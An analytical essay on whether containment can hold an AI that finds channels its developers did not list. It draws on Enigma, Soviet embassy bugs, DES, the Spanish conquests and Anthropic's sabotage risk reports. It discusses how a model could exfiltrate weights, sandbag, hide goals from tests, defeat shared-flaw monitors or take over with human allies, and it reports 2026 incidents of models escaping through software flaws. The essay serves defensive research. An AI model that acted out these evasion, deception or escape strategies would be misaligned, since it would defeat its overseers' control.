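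In 1939, German investigators had good evidence that somebody had read Enigma messages, but they set it aside because they could not work out how. Later investigators blamed their losses on causes they already knew about. The Allies encouraged this, for instance by sending a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy before attacking it. A developer whose AI leaks through an unknown channel could make the same mistake by looking for a familiar cause of the effects she sees.

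The Allies were better at one kind of codebreaking, but the Germans had successes in it too. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of *The Enigma Traitors*, German naval codebreakers broke Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British used to manage the Atlantic convoys. The British found out partly by reading Enigma, and replaced the cipher in June 1943. They also worried that the Germans could read messages from Typex, the British cipher machine, in North Africa. When they decided to upgrade the army's equipment immediately, they discovered that codebreakers at Bletchley Park were using dozens of the scarce improved machines.

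The Allies drew a more general lesson from their success and set up specialist teams to attack their own side's ciphers and monitor traffic for mistakes, as Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* describes. In February 1942, without proof of any break, the German navy took the precaution of giving its Atlantic U-boats an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could hardly read their messages for ten months.

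### A wooden seal and sixteen typewriters

In August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, a carved wooden copy of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the study of his official residence for seven years. The Americans expected the Soviets to eavesdrop and searched for hidden microphones, but the microphones they knew about needed a wire or a battery.

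The device in the seal had neither. It was a small metal chamber with a thin membrane and an aerial, and it did nothing until somebody outside aimed a radio beam at it. Voices in the room then made the membrane vibrate, which altered the signal that came back. A search at any other time would have found no transmission.

The Americans learned of the listening device by luck, when a British radio operator in Moscow overheard an American conversation on the air in 1951. The first searches found nothing. In September 1952, technicians asked the new ambassador, George Kennan, to dictate while they searched, so that the Soviets would have something to listen to. Kennan recalls in his memoirs that he read out an old diplomatic dispatch. The signal led the technicians to the device in the seal.

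Leon Theremin, already famous for inventing an electronic musical instrument, designed the device while the Soviets had him working in a prison laboratory. Soviet engineers had one good idea, based on physics that engineers elsewhere understood, but no general lead over American engineers. British engineers soon built their own version of the device.

Three decades later the Soviets used a different route in the same city. *Learning from the Enemy* (2012), Sharon Maneki's official history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes the response, Project GUNMAN. After an allied country found a bug in its own embassy's equipment, the NSA replaced about eleven tons of electronic equipment at the American embassy in 1984 and X-rayed the old machines in Maryland. Technicians found Soviet devices in 16 electric typewriters from the embassy and the Leningrad consulate. The devices, the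 earliest of which dated from 1976, sensed the movements of the typewriter's mechanism and transmitted what was being typed.

The embassy had guarded its cipher machines closely and searched its rooms for microphones. But secretaries typed many secrets in plain English before anyone enciphered them, so the Soviets could read them through bugs in the typewriters without breaking a cipher or overhearing a conversation. Earlier inspections had missed the bugs, partly because the Soviets could switch them off remotely. The Soviets evidently understood the risk, since Maneki notes that their own embassies had orders to use manual typewriters for classified work.

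The seal and the typewriters both came in through channels the Americans had opened on purpose, the seal as a gift and the typewriters as office supplies. The defenders knew a fair number of ways to overhear a room, but knowing about the seal did not help them think of the typewriters. Still, the embassy survived both bugging operations, and once the Americans knew about each device, they could remove it and search for others like it.

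### What the designers of DES knew

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM designed in the 1970s with advice from the NSA. The US government adopted it for civilian use in 1977. The surprised defenders were cryptographers outside IBM and the NSA, who had to judge DES and design their own ciphers.

DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using fixed tables of substitutions. Its designers did not explain how they had chosen the tables, and some outsiders reasonably suspected that the tables hid a deliberate weakness. The outsiders also worried, with good reason, about the key, which was short enough that a rich attacker might try every possibility.

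In 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Some differences in the output appear more often than chance would produce, and these reveal information about the key. The attack was hardly practical against DES, because the best pattern of differences survives two rounds only about once in 234 tries, and the attack needs it to survive six such two-round steps. That happens about once in 234⁶ tries, or roughly 160 trillion. The Japanese cipher FEAL, from 1987, was much weaker. Biham and Shamir could break its eight-round version with fewer than 2,000 chosen messages.

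Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained the difference in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The team knew about the method by 1974, about sixteen years before Biham and Shamir published it, and chose the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

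The outsiders had therefore noticed that somebody had chosen the tables carefully, but had guessed the wrong purpose. They were not careless or untalented, but the NSA could read everything they published while keeping its own results secret, and that kind of lead can last as long as the secret does.

The abler side had blind spots too. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, which needed about 2⁴³ messages, fewer than differential cryptanalysis, and DES shows no sign that its designers had prepared for it. DES finally became unusable because of its short key, a danger that had been known for about twenty years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had warned about it in 1977, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

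### The conquest of Mexico

Writers on AI often cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico, which destroyed the Aztec state. *The end is nigh*, a hostile review by Ball (2025), summarises a parable from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in which the Aztecs confidently await the Spanish invaders, not knowing that guns exist. The parable makes the same point as the air conditioner example, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from it that a superintelligence would probably attack with technology "that we didn't understand was allowed by the rules" (quoted in Quirk, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*).

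*Foyle's Shortform* has a longer, spoken version. An Aztec on the coast sees a ship bigger than his people could build. A companion works out how many men it could carry and thinks their warriors can beat them. Someone else suggests that the strangers might have sticks that make a noise, after which you fall over, and is told that nobody knows how to make such a stick.

The parable is a fair reply to people who won't worry about a danger until someone explains exactly how it would work, but it is less accurate as history. Within months of the landing, the Aztecs learned what Spanish weapons could do, and they kept fighting for more than a year after driving the Spaniards out of their capital. Guns were also a minor part of the Spanish advantage.

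Kokotajlo (2020) makes a more careful argument from three conquests in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and in 1521 he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, which had more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532 and took its ruler hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

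Kokotajlo argues that none of these Europeans had an overwhelming technical advantage, and that all of them knew little about the places they attacked and quarrelled with other Europeans throughout. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans succeeded because they also had strategic and diplomatic skill, which they had gained from earlier conquests.

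He concludes that an AI might take over without godlike technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. It would need to be about as far ahead of its opponents as Cortés was ahead of his, and it could work through human allies. He adds that he is not a historian and that these cases prove nothing about AI.

Matthew Barnett, later a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquests succeeded. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the new Aztec ruler along with a large part of the population. In Peru an epidemic had killed the emperor before Pizarro arrived, and the struggle over the succession became a civil war. If disease explains the Spanish victories, they show how dangerous epidemics are but little about small advantages in skill.

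Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading several histories. He replies that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He also argues that Cortés had about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan, so even if an epidemic had killed nine in ten of its warriors, they would still have outnumbered his by a hundred to one. Barnett answered that a society which loses so many people also loses its leaders and its ability to organise, so its strength may fall much further than its numbers. This seems right in general, though losses of 90 per cent are estimates for a century of epidemics, and the first one killed a much smaller share.

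Kokotajlo tested his view by writing down predictions before reading William Prescott's 1840s history of the conquests, and posted the results in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He now ranked horses as the most important technology, then steel armour and weapons, then guns. Ships may belong higher, since a small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan proved extremely important. The Aztecs gathered excellent intelligence about Cortés from the start, but they learned about cavalry and cannon mainly by losing battles. Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at more than 10 per cent, and possibly more than half.

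That estimate rests largely on Prescott's account that Cortés had ruled Mexico through its captive emperor, Moctezuma, for several months before smallpox arrived. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that Moctezuma remained in charge during those months, and that Cortés later invented Moctezuma's surrender to justify a war he had no permission to fight. If Restall is right, Kokotajlo's best evidence that the Spaniards could have won without the epidemic is mostly Cortés's propaganda.

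Restall's earlier book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasises the allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors took part in the final assault, so at most about one attacker in 80 was Spanish. The Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of these warriors, were old enemies of the Aztecs and had their own reasons to fight. According to Restall, Spanish expeditions routinely sought such allies. He thinks the 1536 siege of Cuzco, in Peru, would probably have wiped out Pizarro's forces if Andean allies had not helped them.

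Historians disagree about how much technology contributed to the Spanish conquest. Restall counts steel weapons among the main causes, after disease and the divisions among indigenous peoples. Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), gives technology a larger role. She also rejects the old story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, and says they understood quite quickly what they were facing.

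The Spaniards' reliance on allies weakens the claim that 500 men conquered an empire, but it doesn't remove the worry about AI, because an AI could also find people who hoped to use it against their rivals. The Tlaxcalans reasonably sided with the Spaniards against a familiar enemy and did not foresee that they would end up under Spanish rule. The Aztecs knew that the Tlaxcalans hated them, but missed how dangerous that hatred would become once somebody could organise it.

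A commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions also questioned whether these events should be called conquests, since most people in the region did not come under real Spanish control until much later. Kokotajlo replied in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that the important date is when the defenders lose their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if the worst effects take another century. This is the right test for AI as well, and it means that a defender could lose that chance without noticing.

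Smallpox supports step 3 of the boxing argument, that a defender's list of threats can be incomplete, better than the guns do. Nobody on either side knew how the disease spread, so neither could have put it on a list of weapons. But the epidemic is not evidence for step 4, that abler adversaries find what is missing from the list, because Cortés did not find that route by being clever.

### Where weaker defenders held

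Kokotajlo anticipates the charge that he cherry-picked his cases. He points out that all three conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, and that he predicted a third example before he looked for one and found Albuquerque. He also writes that the conquistadors' record was not one of many failures and a few successes.

Some Spanish and Portuguese campaigns failed or met long resistance. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico alive. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513. Chinese fleets drove off Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522, and the Chinese then copied Portuguese cannons. The Maya had no single capital whose fall would end the war, and their last independent kingdom survived until 1697.

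The Mapuche of southern Chile held out longer still. Spaniards invaded their country in the 1540s with horses, steel and experience from the conquests of Mexico and Peru. In 1553 the Mapuche, led by Lautaro, killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. Lautaro had spent years as Valdivia's servant and had seen how his cavalry fought. The Mapuche adopted horses and long pikes, and between 1598 and 1604 they destroyed or emptied the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River. Spain accepted the river as a frontier in 1641.

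The Mapuche did not foresee Spanish methods any better than the Aztecs had, but they survived their early defeats and learned from them. They had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture, and the Spaniards had less to gain because the region had no city like Tenochtitlan. The Mapuche kept pace while their adversary changed slowly, and they stayed independent until the Chilean army, whose modern rifles and telegraph they could not match, occupied their land between 1861 and 1883.

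A few defences do not require the defender to keep pace. With a one-time pad, the sender adds a random secret number to each letter of a message and never uses the same numbers again. If *m* is the message, *k* the key and *c* the result, then

*c* = *m* + *k*

where the sum starts again from zero after the last letter of the alphabet. For any message *m* of the right length, exactly one key, *c* − *m*, would have produced the text the enemy sees. If all keys are equally likely, the text reveals nothing about the message beyond its length. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949, and it holds however intelligent the enemy is.

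The Soviet Union used one-time pads, but in 1942 its printers duplicated thousands of pages. When two messages share a key, subtracting one encrypted message from the other removes the key and leaves *m*₁ − *m*₂, which skilled analysts can sometimes untangle. In a project called Venona, American and British codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages. They made no comparable progress on messages whose keys the Soviets had used only once. The proof that one-time pads are unbreakable was sound, but it assumes that no key is reused, and the printers had broken that assumption. The proof also covers only the message in transit, so a one-time pad would not have protected a letter typed on one of the embassy's altered typewriters.

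### What selected cases can support

Enigma, the seal, the typewriters and the fall of Tenochtitlan are famous because the defence failed. This makes them useless for estimating how often defences fail. If *f* is the share of defences that fail against an abler adversary, *u* the chance that a failure becomes a well-known story, and *h* the chance that a success does, then the share of failures among the well-known stories is

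*fu* / (*fu* + (1 − *f*)*h*)

Suppose that only 5 per cent of defences fail, but that one in five failures becomes well known, compared with one in a hundred successes. Failures then make up 51 per cent of the well-known cases. There is also a bias in the other direction, because failures that the defenders never discover go unreported. If the Allies had never revealed that they had broken Enigma, it would still look like a success.

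The cases are better evidence for step 3, because a few examples, such as the processor flaws of 2018, are enough to show that experts can be wrong about a system for years. The defenders here all learned the truth from a stray radio signal, an ally's warning or somebody else's publication, rather than from a routine check. Routine checks may well catch many other routes early, but those cases don't become famous.

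The gaps in ability were small by the standards of the AI debate, and most were confined to one field. This counts against the idea that defenders are safe until they face something vastly more intelligent. The small gaps also limit what the cases can show about ruin, because surprised defenders often recovered. Britain changed its convoy cipher, the United States cleared its embassy, and cryptographers began testing new ciphers against differential cryptanalysis. The first surprise had left them able to respond. The Aztecs also had a chance to recover after they drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520, but smallpox reached the city within months, and he returned with ships the following year.

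## What closing known channels still achieves

Guarding the rooms of the American embassy in Moscow was still worthwhile, even though technicians found Soviet bugs in its typewriters. It had forced the Soviets to build something much more elaborate than a hidden microphone, and the bugs worked only on machines they had managed to alter. People who favour restricting AI argue similarly that a box may leak, but an AI in a good one has fewer easy ways to do harm, works more slowly, can send out less, and is more likely to be noticed.

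### Limiting how much can pass

In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) examines whether its model Claude Opus 4 might deliberately do serious damage. One worry is that the model could copy its own weights, the numbers adjusted in training, to a computer outside the company. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic therefore limits how fast data can leave its data centres and puts the weights under the joint control of two people.

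Suppose the weights take up a terabyte, or a million megabytes. A thief could copy them in about 17 minutes at 1,000 megabytes a second, but at one megabyte a second the copying would take more than eleven days, and the thief would have to hide it all that time. Anthropic thinks its measures give fairly strong protection against an AI agent less capable than a human expert. But a battery recipe of a few thousand characters would take a fraction of a second to send even at the slower speed, so limiting the transfer speed doesn't solve Alice's problem.

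### Permit-lists and block-lists

A defender can use a block-list, which forbids the listed actions and permits everything else, or a permit-list, which permits only the listed actions.

Suppose a librarian looks after a school computer that can reach 10,000 websites. Fifty of them are harmful, and she knows about 40 of those. If she blocks the 40, pupils can still reach the other ten. If she instead permits only 20 sites that she has read carefully, pupils cannot reach any of the ten, even though she has never heard of them, but they also lose 9,930 harmless sites.

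Mistakes in the permit-list are also easier for her to catch. If she leaves out a useful site, a pupil complains and she adds it, whereas she may not hear about a harmful site missing from the block-list until it has hurt somebody. The permit-list is therefore better against unknown channels, as long as users can tolerate the refusals.

Closing known channels still leaves the permitted channel open. One of the 20 sites, which the librarian approved for its articles, might have a comments page where a pupil could write to strangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out through flaws in software that the company had deliberately left within their reach. Alice's recipe also arrives by a permitted route, the only one her developers were sure they wanted.

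A permit-list also controls only what passes through the software that enforces it. The librarian's software can block a website, but if a computer leaks information through its power supply, no request reaches the software. Permit-lists tend to grow, too. Someone who uses an AI agent to manage her household will probably permit email first, then her calendar, and then her bank.

### What detection does to the odds

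An AI with 30 independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of working, has about a 79 per cent chance of success if it can try them all. If it tries them one at a time, and each failure has a 20 per cent chance of leading people to notice and shut it down, its chance of success falls to about 21 per cent.

The AI's first try works 5 per cent of the time. It gets a second try only if the first fails and nobody stops it, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent. The second try therefore adds 0.76 × 5, or 3.8 percentage points, the third adds 2.9, and so on. If *p* is the chance that a route works and *d* the chance that a failure ends the attempt, the total for a long series of tries is close to

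*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

Here the AI's chance of success is 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or about 21 per cent. It has fallen by almost three-quarters, although the defender has not closed any routes.

| Chance that a failure ends the attempt | 10 routes | 30 routes | 300 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 79% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| 20% | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

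The right-hand columns contain the best answer to the problem of unlisted channels. Without detection, an AI with 300 routes is almost certain to find one that works. If one failure in five ends the attempt, an AI with 300 routes does hardly better than one with 30, because it rarely lasts long enough to try the extra ones. A defender who would notice failures can therefore tolerate a very incomplete list.

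Detection also changes which restrictions are worth having. If each failure has a 20 per cent chance of ending the attempt, closing 20 of the 30 routes lowers the AI's chance of success only from 21 to 19 per cent, while making every route half as likely to work lowers it to 11 per cent. Closing the easiest routes has a similar effect if the remaining routes are harder, because the AI then fails more often before it succeeds.

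A more capable AI would fail less often and probably leave fewer traces when it did. If each route works 10 per cent of the time and only one failure in 20 ends the attempt, the chance of success with 30 routes is 68 per cent. If each route works half the time, the chance is 83 per cent even when one failure in five ends the attempt. Detection is therefore most useful against less capable adversaries, which worry people least.

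The calculation also assumes that failures are visible and that someone acts on them. AISI's staff acted quickly in July 2026, while OpenAI missed the importance of an earlier warning sign. The response also has to end the attempt, because if the developers close the route the AI has just tried and restart the AI, it loses only one of its 30 routes.

Anthropic relies on this kind of reasoning. In its February 2026 risk report, it expects that catching even a low percentage of attempts at some kinds of sabotage would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the rest. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the company's August 2026 report, breaks the reasoning into four steps: a model that does harm will probably try several times, many of those attempts will be monitored, Anthropic will detect at least one of them, and it will then prevent serious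 harm. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 66 per cent of the time.

The step most open to doubt is that the model will try several times. Anthropic argued in the pilot report that a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, since people would then give it less to do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, disagreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), arguing that a misaligned model might hide its abilities and wait for a better opportunity. While it waited, there would be no failed attempts for people to detect.

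Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is more hopeful. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he argues that if AI improves gradually, people will probably see minor versions of a safety problem before extreme ones. He expects fairly important systems to fail without destroying the world, and developers to learn from those failures. The incidents of July 2026 fit this expectation well, since they did limited damage and both organisations investigated them. But they do not show whether a system that deceived its developers would also fail in minor ways first.

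### Repairing known flaws

Closing a known channel takes work, and defenders of ordinary software are falling behind. But attackers exploit very few of the available flaws. VulnCheck put the share at about 1.4 per cent for the first half of 2026. If that rate held for the whole year, attackers would have exploited around 1,400 of the 100,000 flaws recorded by mid-November. A defender who repaired those 1,400 first would get most of the benefit with a small part of the effort.

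A defender cannot know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, though she can guess from how common the software is and how easy each flaw is to use. Data on exploited flaws also describes attackers who can choose the easiest of many targets. An AI confined to one computer could use only the flaws in that computer, and it might use some that human criminals ignore.

Flaws take longer to fix than to find because a program's maintainers have to confirm each flaw, then write and test a correction, which users then have to install. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Only about 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed, though some maintainers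 may have made repairs that are not recorded in the ledger.

If AI finds 100 flaws a week in a set of programs and the maintainers can fix 60, the backlog grows by about 2,000 a year. Each flaw in the backlog is a known channel that is still open. AI can also help write the fixes, so the backlog need not grow forever. For now, though, a defender who says she has closed the known channels may well have left some of them open.

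### Several safeguards in series

Since any one restriction may fail, defenders of AI systems use defence in depth, as nuclear engineers do. Suppose an attempt has to get past three safeguards, each of which misses one attempt in ten. If the safeguards fail independently, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three.

Developers are layering safeguards to limit the effect of any one failure, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The full 2026 report compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another (described in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*). It concludes that layered safeguards will be necessary, along with measures that help society cope when they fail (summarised in CADE's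 *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*).

The weakness of defence in depth is that the safeguards may share a flaw. Suppose that each of three safeguards still misses one attempt in ten, but 2 per cent of all attempts use a flaw that all three share. Those attempts always succeed, so slightly more than 2 per cent get through, about 20 times as many as if the safeguards failed independently. A fourth safeguard with the same flaw would make almost no difference. The fire at Browns Ferry exposed a shared flaw by accident, but an adversary who knew about such a flaw would use it every time.

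AI safeguards are especially likely to share flaws when developers use a model to check another copy of itself. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, METR points out that whatever made one copy misbehave might also affect the copies meant to catch it. METR recommends using several different models for important reviews and having people check their judgements. This should make shared flaws less likely, although models from different companies learn from much the same text and so may share blind spots.

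A safeguard can also be missing from a place where everyone assumes it is working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. For eleven months, the filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors. The danger there came from people rather than a misaligned AI, but any developer could make the same mistake. Multiplying the failure rates of all the safeguards on Anthropic's list would have given the wrong overall failure rate for those conversations.

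### Arguing from a list of pathways

Anthropic's sabotage reports are the most detailed public attempts to argue that a particular AI is safe enough to use. They start from a list of known channels and state that the list may be incomplete.

The pilot report describes nine pathways by which Claude Opus 4 might prepare the way for a catastrophe. For each one, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. It also rates the factors that reduce the risk as strong, moderate or weak. Here are four of the nine, with two of the factors.

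| Pathway | What the model would have to do | Lack of motive | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Easy things, very often | Strong | Weak |
| Leaking the company's secrets | Easy things, rarely | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself to an outside computer | Hard things, rarely | Moderate | Strong |
| Skewing the decisions of major governments | Moderately hard things, very often | Strong | Moderate |

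Safeguards are the main protection against a model copying itself, which requires a difficult action that people would probably notice. They do little to stop a model from doing bad research on purpose, because a model that deliberately makes a few extra mistakes looks much like one that is doing its best. For that risk, Anthropic's case depends mainly on evidence that the model doesn't want to do bad research.

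Anthropic concludes that the overall risk is very low but not negligible. It claims that the same general evidence about what Opus 4 can do, what goals it seems to have and what the safeguards would catch also applies to any severe pathway missing from its list of nine. It does not claim that nine pathways are enough, and says that nobody deeply understands the full range of such risks.

This is a sensible way to deal with an incomplete list. If a model makes obvious errors on any task that takes more than tens of minutes, as Anthropic found Opus 4 often did, it will probably also make them on a pathway nobody has thought of. But the argument depends on rejecting step 4, that the adversary is more capable than the defender, so it gets weaker with each new model. Anthropic expected that models in the near future might be able to deliberately undermine many of its safeguards and tests.

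METR agreed that if the risk from each of the nine pathways was low, the overall risk was low too. It also found a gap in the analysis of one of those pathways. Anthropic had considered how a model might carry out safety research badly, but METR thought it had paid too little attention to how a model might steer researchers towards the wrong questions.

Anthropic's early 2026 report on Opus 4.6 listed eight pathways, down from nine. It no longer listed leaks separately, which Anthropic had earlier considered the least well controlled pathway, though also the furthest from causing a catastrophe. METR again accepted that low risk on every listed pathway would mean low risk overall. But it said the case for low risk on one pathway depended on the unstated assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. METR added that it would have been less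 confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI doing AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other problems, METR said, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of that research.

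The August 2026 report has a better way of keeping track of what is missing. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic divides the expected harm as follows:

total = harm by listed pathways + harm by unlisted pathways + harm from misalignment that somebody engineered

This sum includes a term for pathways nobody has listed, unlike the accident estimate for a nuclear plant, so readers can ask how large Anthropic thinks that term is and why. Anthropic thinks it is small. The guide's author finds the reasoning unsatisfying and summarises it as saying that the company tried its best to think of pathways. That summary may be unkind, but nobody has shown how to do much better. In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low".

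### Capability, power and aims

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this discussion pays too much attention to how clever AI might become. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from power, how far it can change the world. They argue that humans became powerful through their tools and not through intelligence alone, so people can make AI more capable without making it equally powerful. They think the usual idea of superintelligence confuses the two and is incoherent.

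On this view, people have many ways to control an AI besides giving it the right aims. The essay lists several that engineers already use, such as circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes wrong, and least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task requires. Least privilege is a permit-list that the defender keeps as short as possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect such controls to stop everything, and they mainly recommend resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reject both the "false comfort of prediction" and the attempt to prevent all harm. They are especially critical of nonproliferation, or keeping advanced AI in few hands. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience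 spreads defences across society. Writing with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly and call resilience the most neglected defence against its risks.

Resilience helps against unknown channels because it does not depend on a list of them. A hospital that keeps copies of its records somewhere safe can restore them after an attack, however the attacker got in. The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives resilience a critical role, and the measures it calls for include stronger critical infrastructure, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. But resilience helps only if people can still recover from the damage. The hospital's copies are no help if the attacker has altered them too, or if the harm is a disease.

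The distinction between capability and power is also less secure than it looks. AlphaZero would lose with a king and three pawns against a full set of pieces, and the rules of chess do not let it look for help outside the board. The models that entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had no such limit, and they used their skill to reach computers that nobody had given them access to. Some people are also handing power over by connecting agents to their email and money. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that both are reasons for stricter control, but this means that the gap between capability and power has to be maintained.

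Yudkowsky and Soares think no combination of restrictions can replace the right aims. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they argue that an AI capable enough to rescue people from other dangerous AI would already have to be aligned. They ask how developers could make an AI that is superhuman in the ways developers want but unable to notice that it would achieve more of its own goals outside their control.

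Yudkowsky and Soares accuse their opponents of changing their description of the AI to suit the question. Its defenders describe a narrow system that only proves theorems when asked whether it is dangerous, but imagine that some unnamed theorem will change the world when asked how it will help. Developers cannot ask it to prove "I am safe to use", because that is not a mathematical statement. Some people have suggested a worldwide rule that AI may only write proofs for automatic checkers. Yudkowsky and Soares think this could perhaps work, but they point out that the rule would then be protecting everyone, and the AI would be contributing nothing.

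Missed channels matter much less if the AI is not looking for them, which is the argument for relying on its aims. Restrictions would still help against its mistakes.

But developers need to know an AI's aims, and they learn about them largely by watching what it does. In its March 2026 review, METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. One reason was that a model may recognise an artificial test and behave differently in it. A developer who removed the restrictions because the AI had passed would be relying entirely on those tests.
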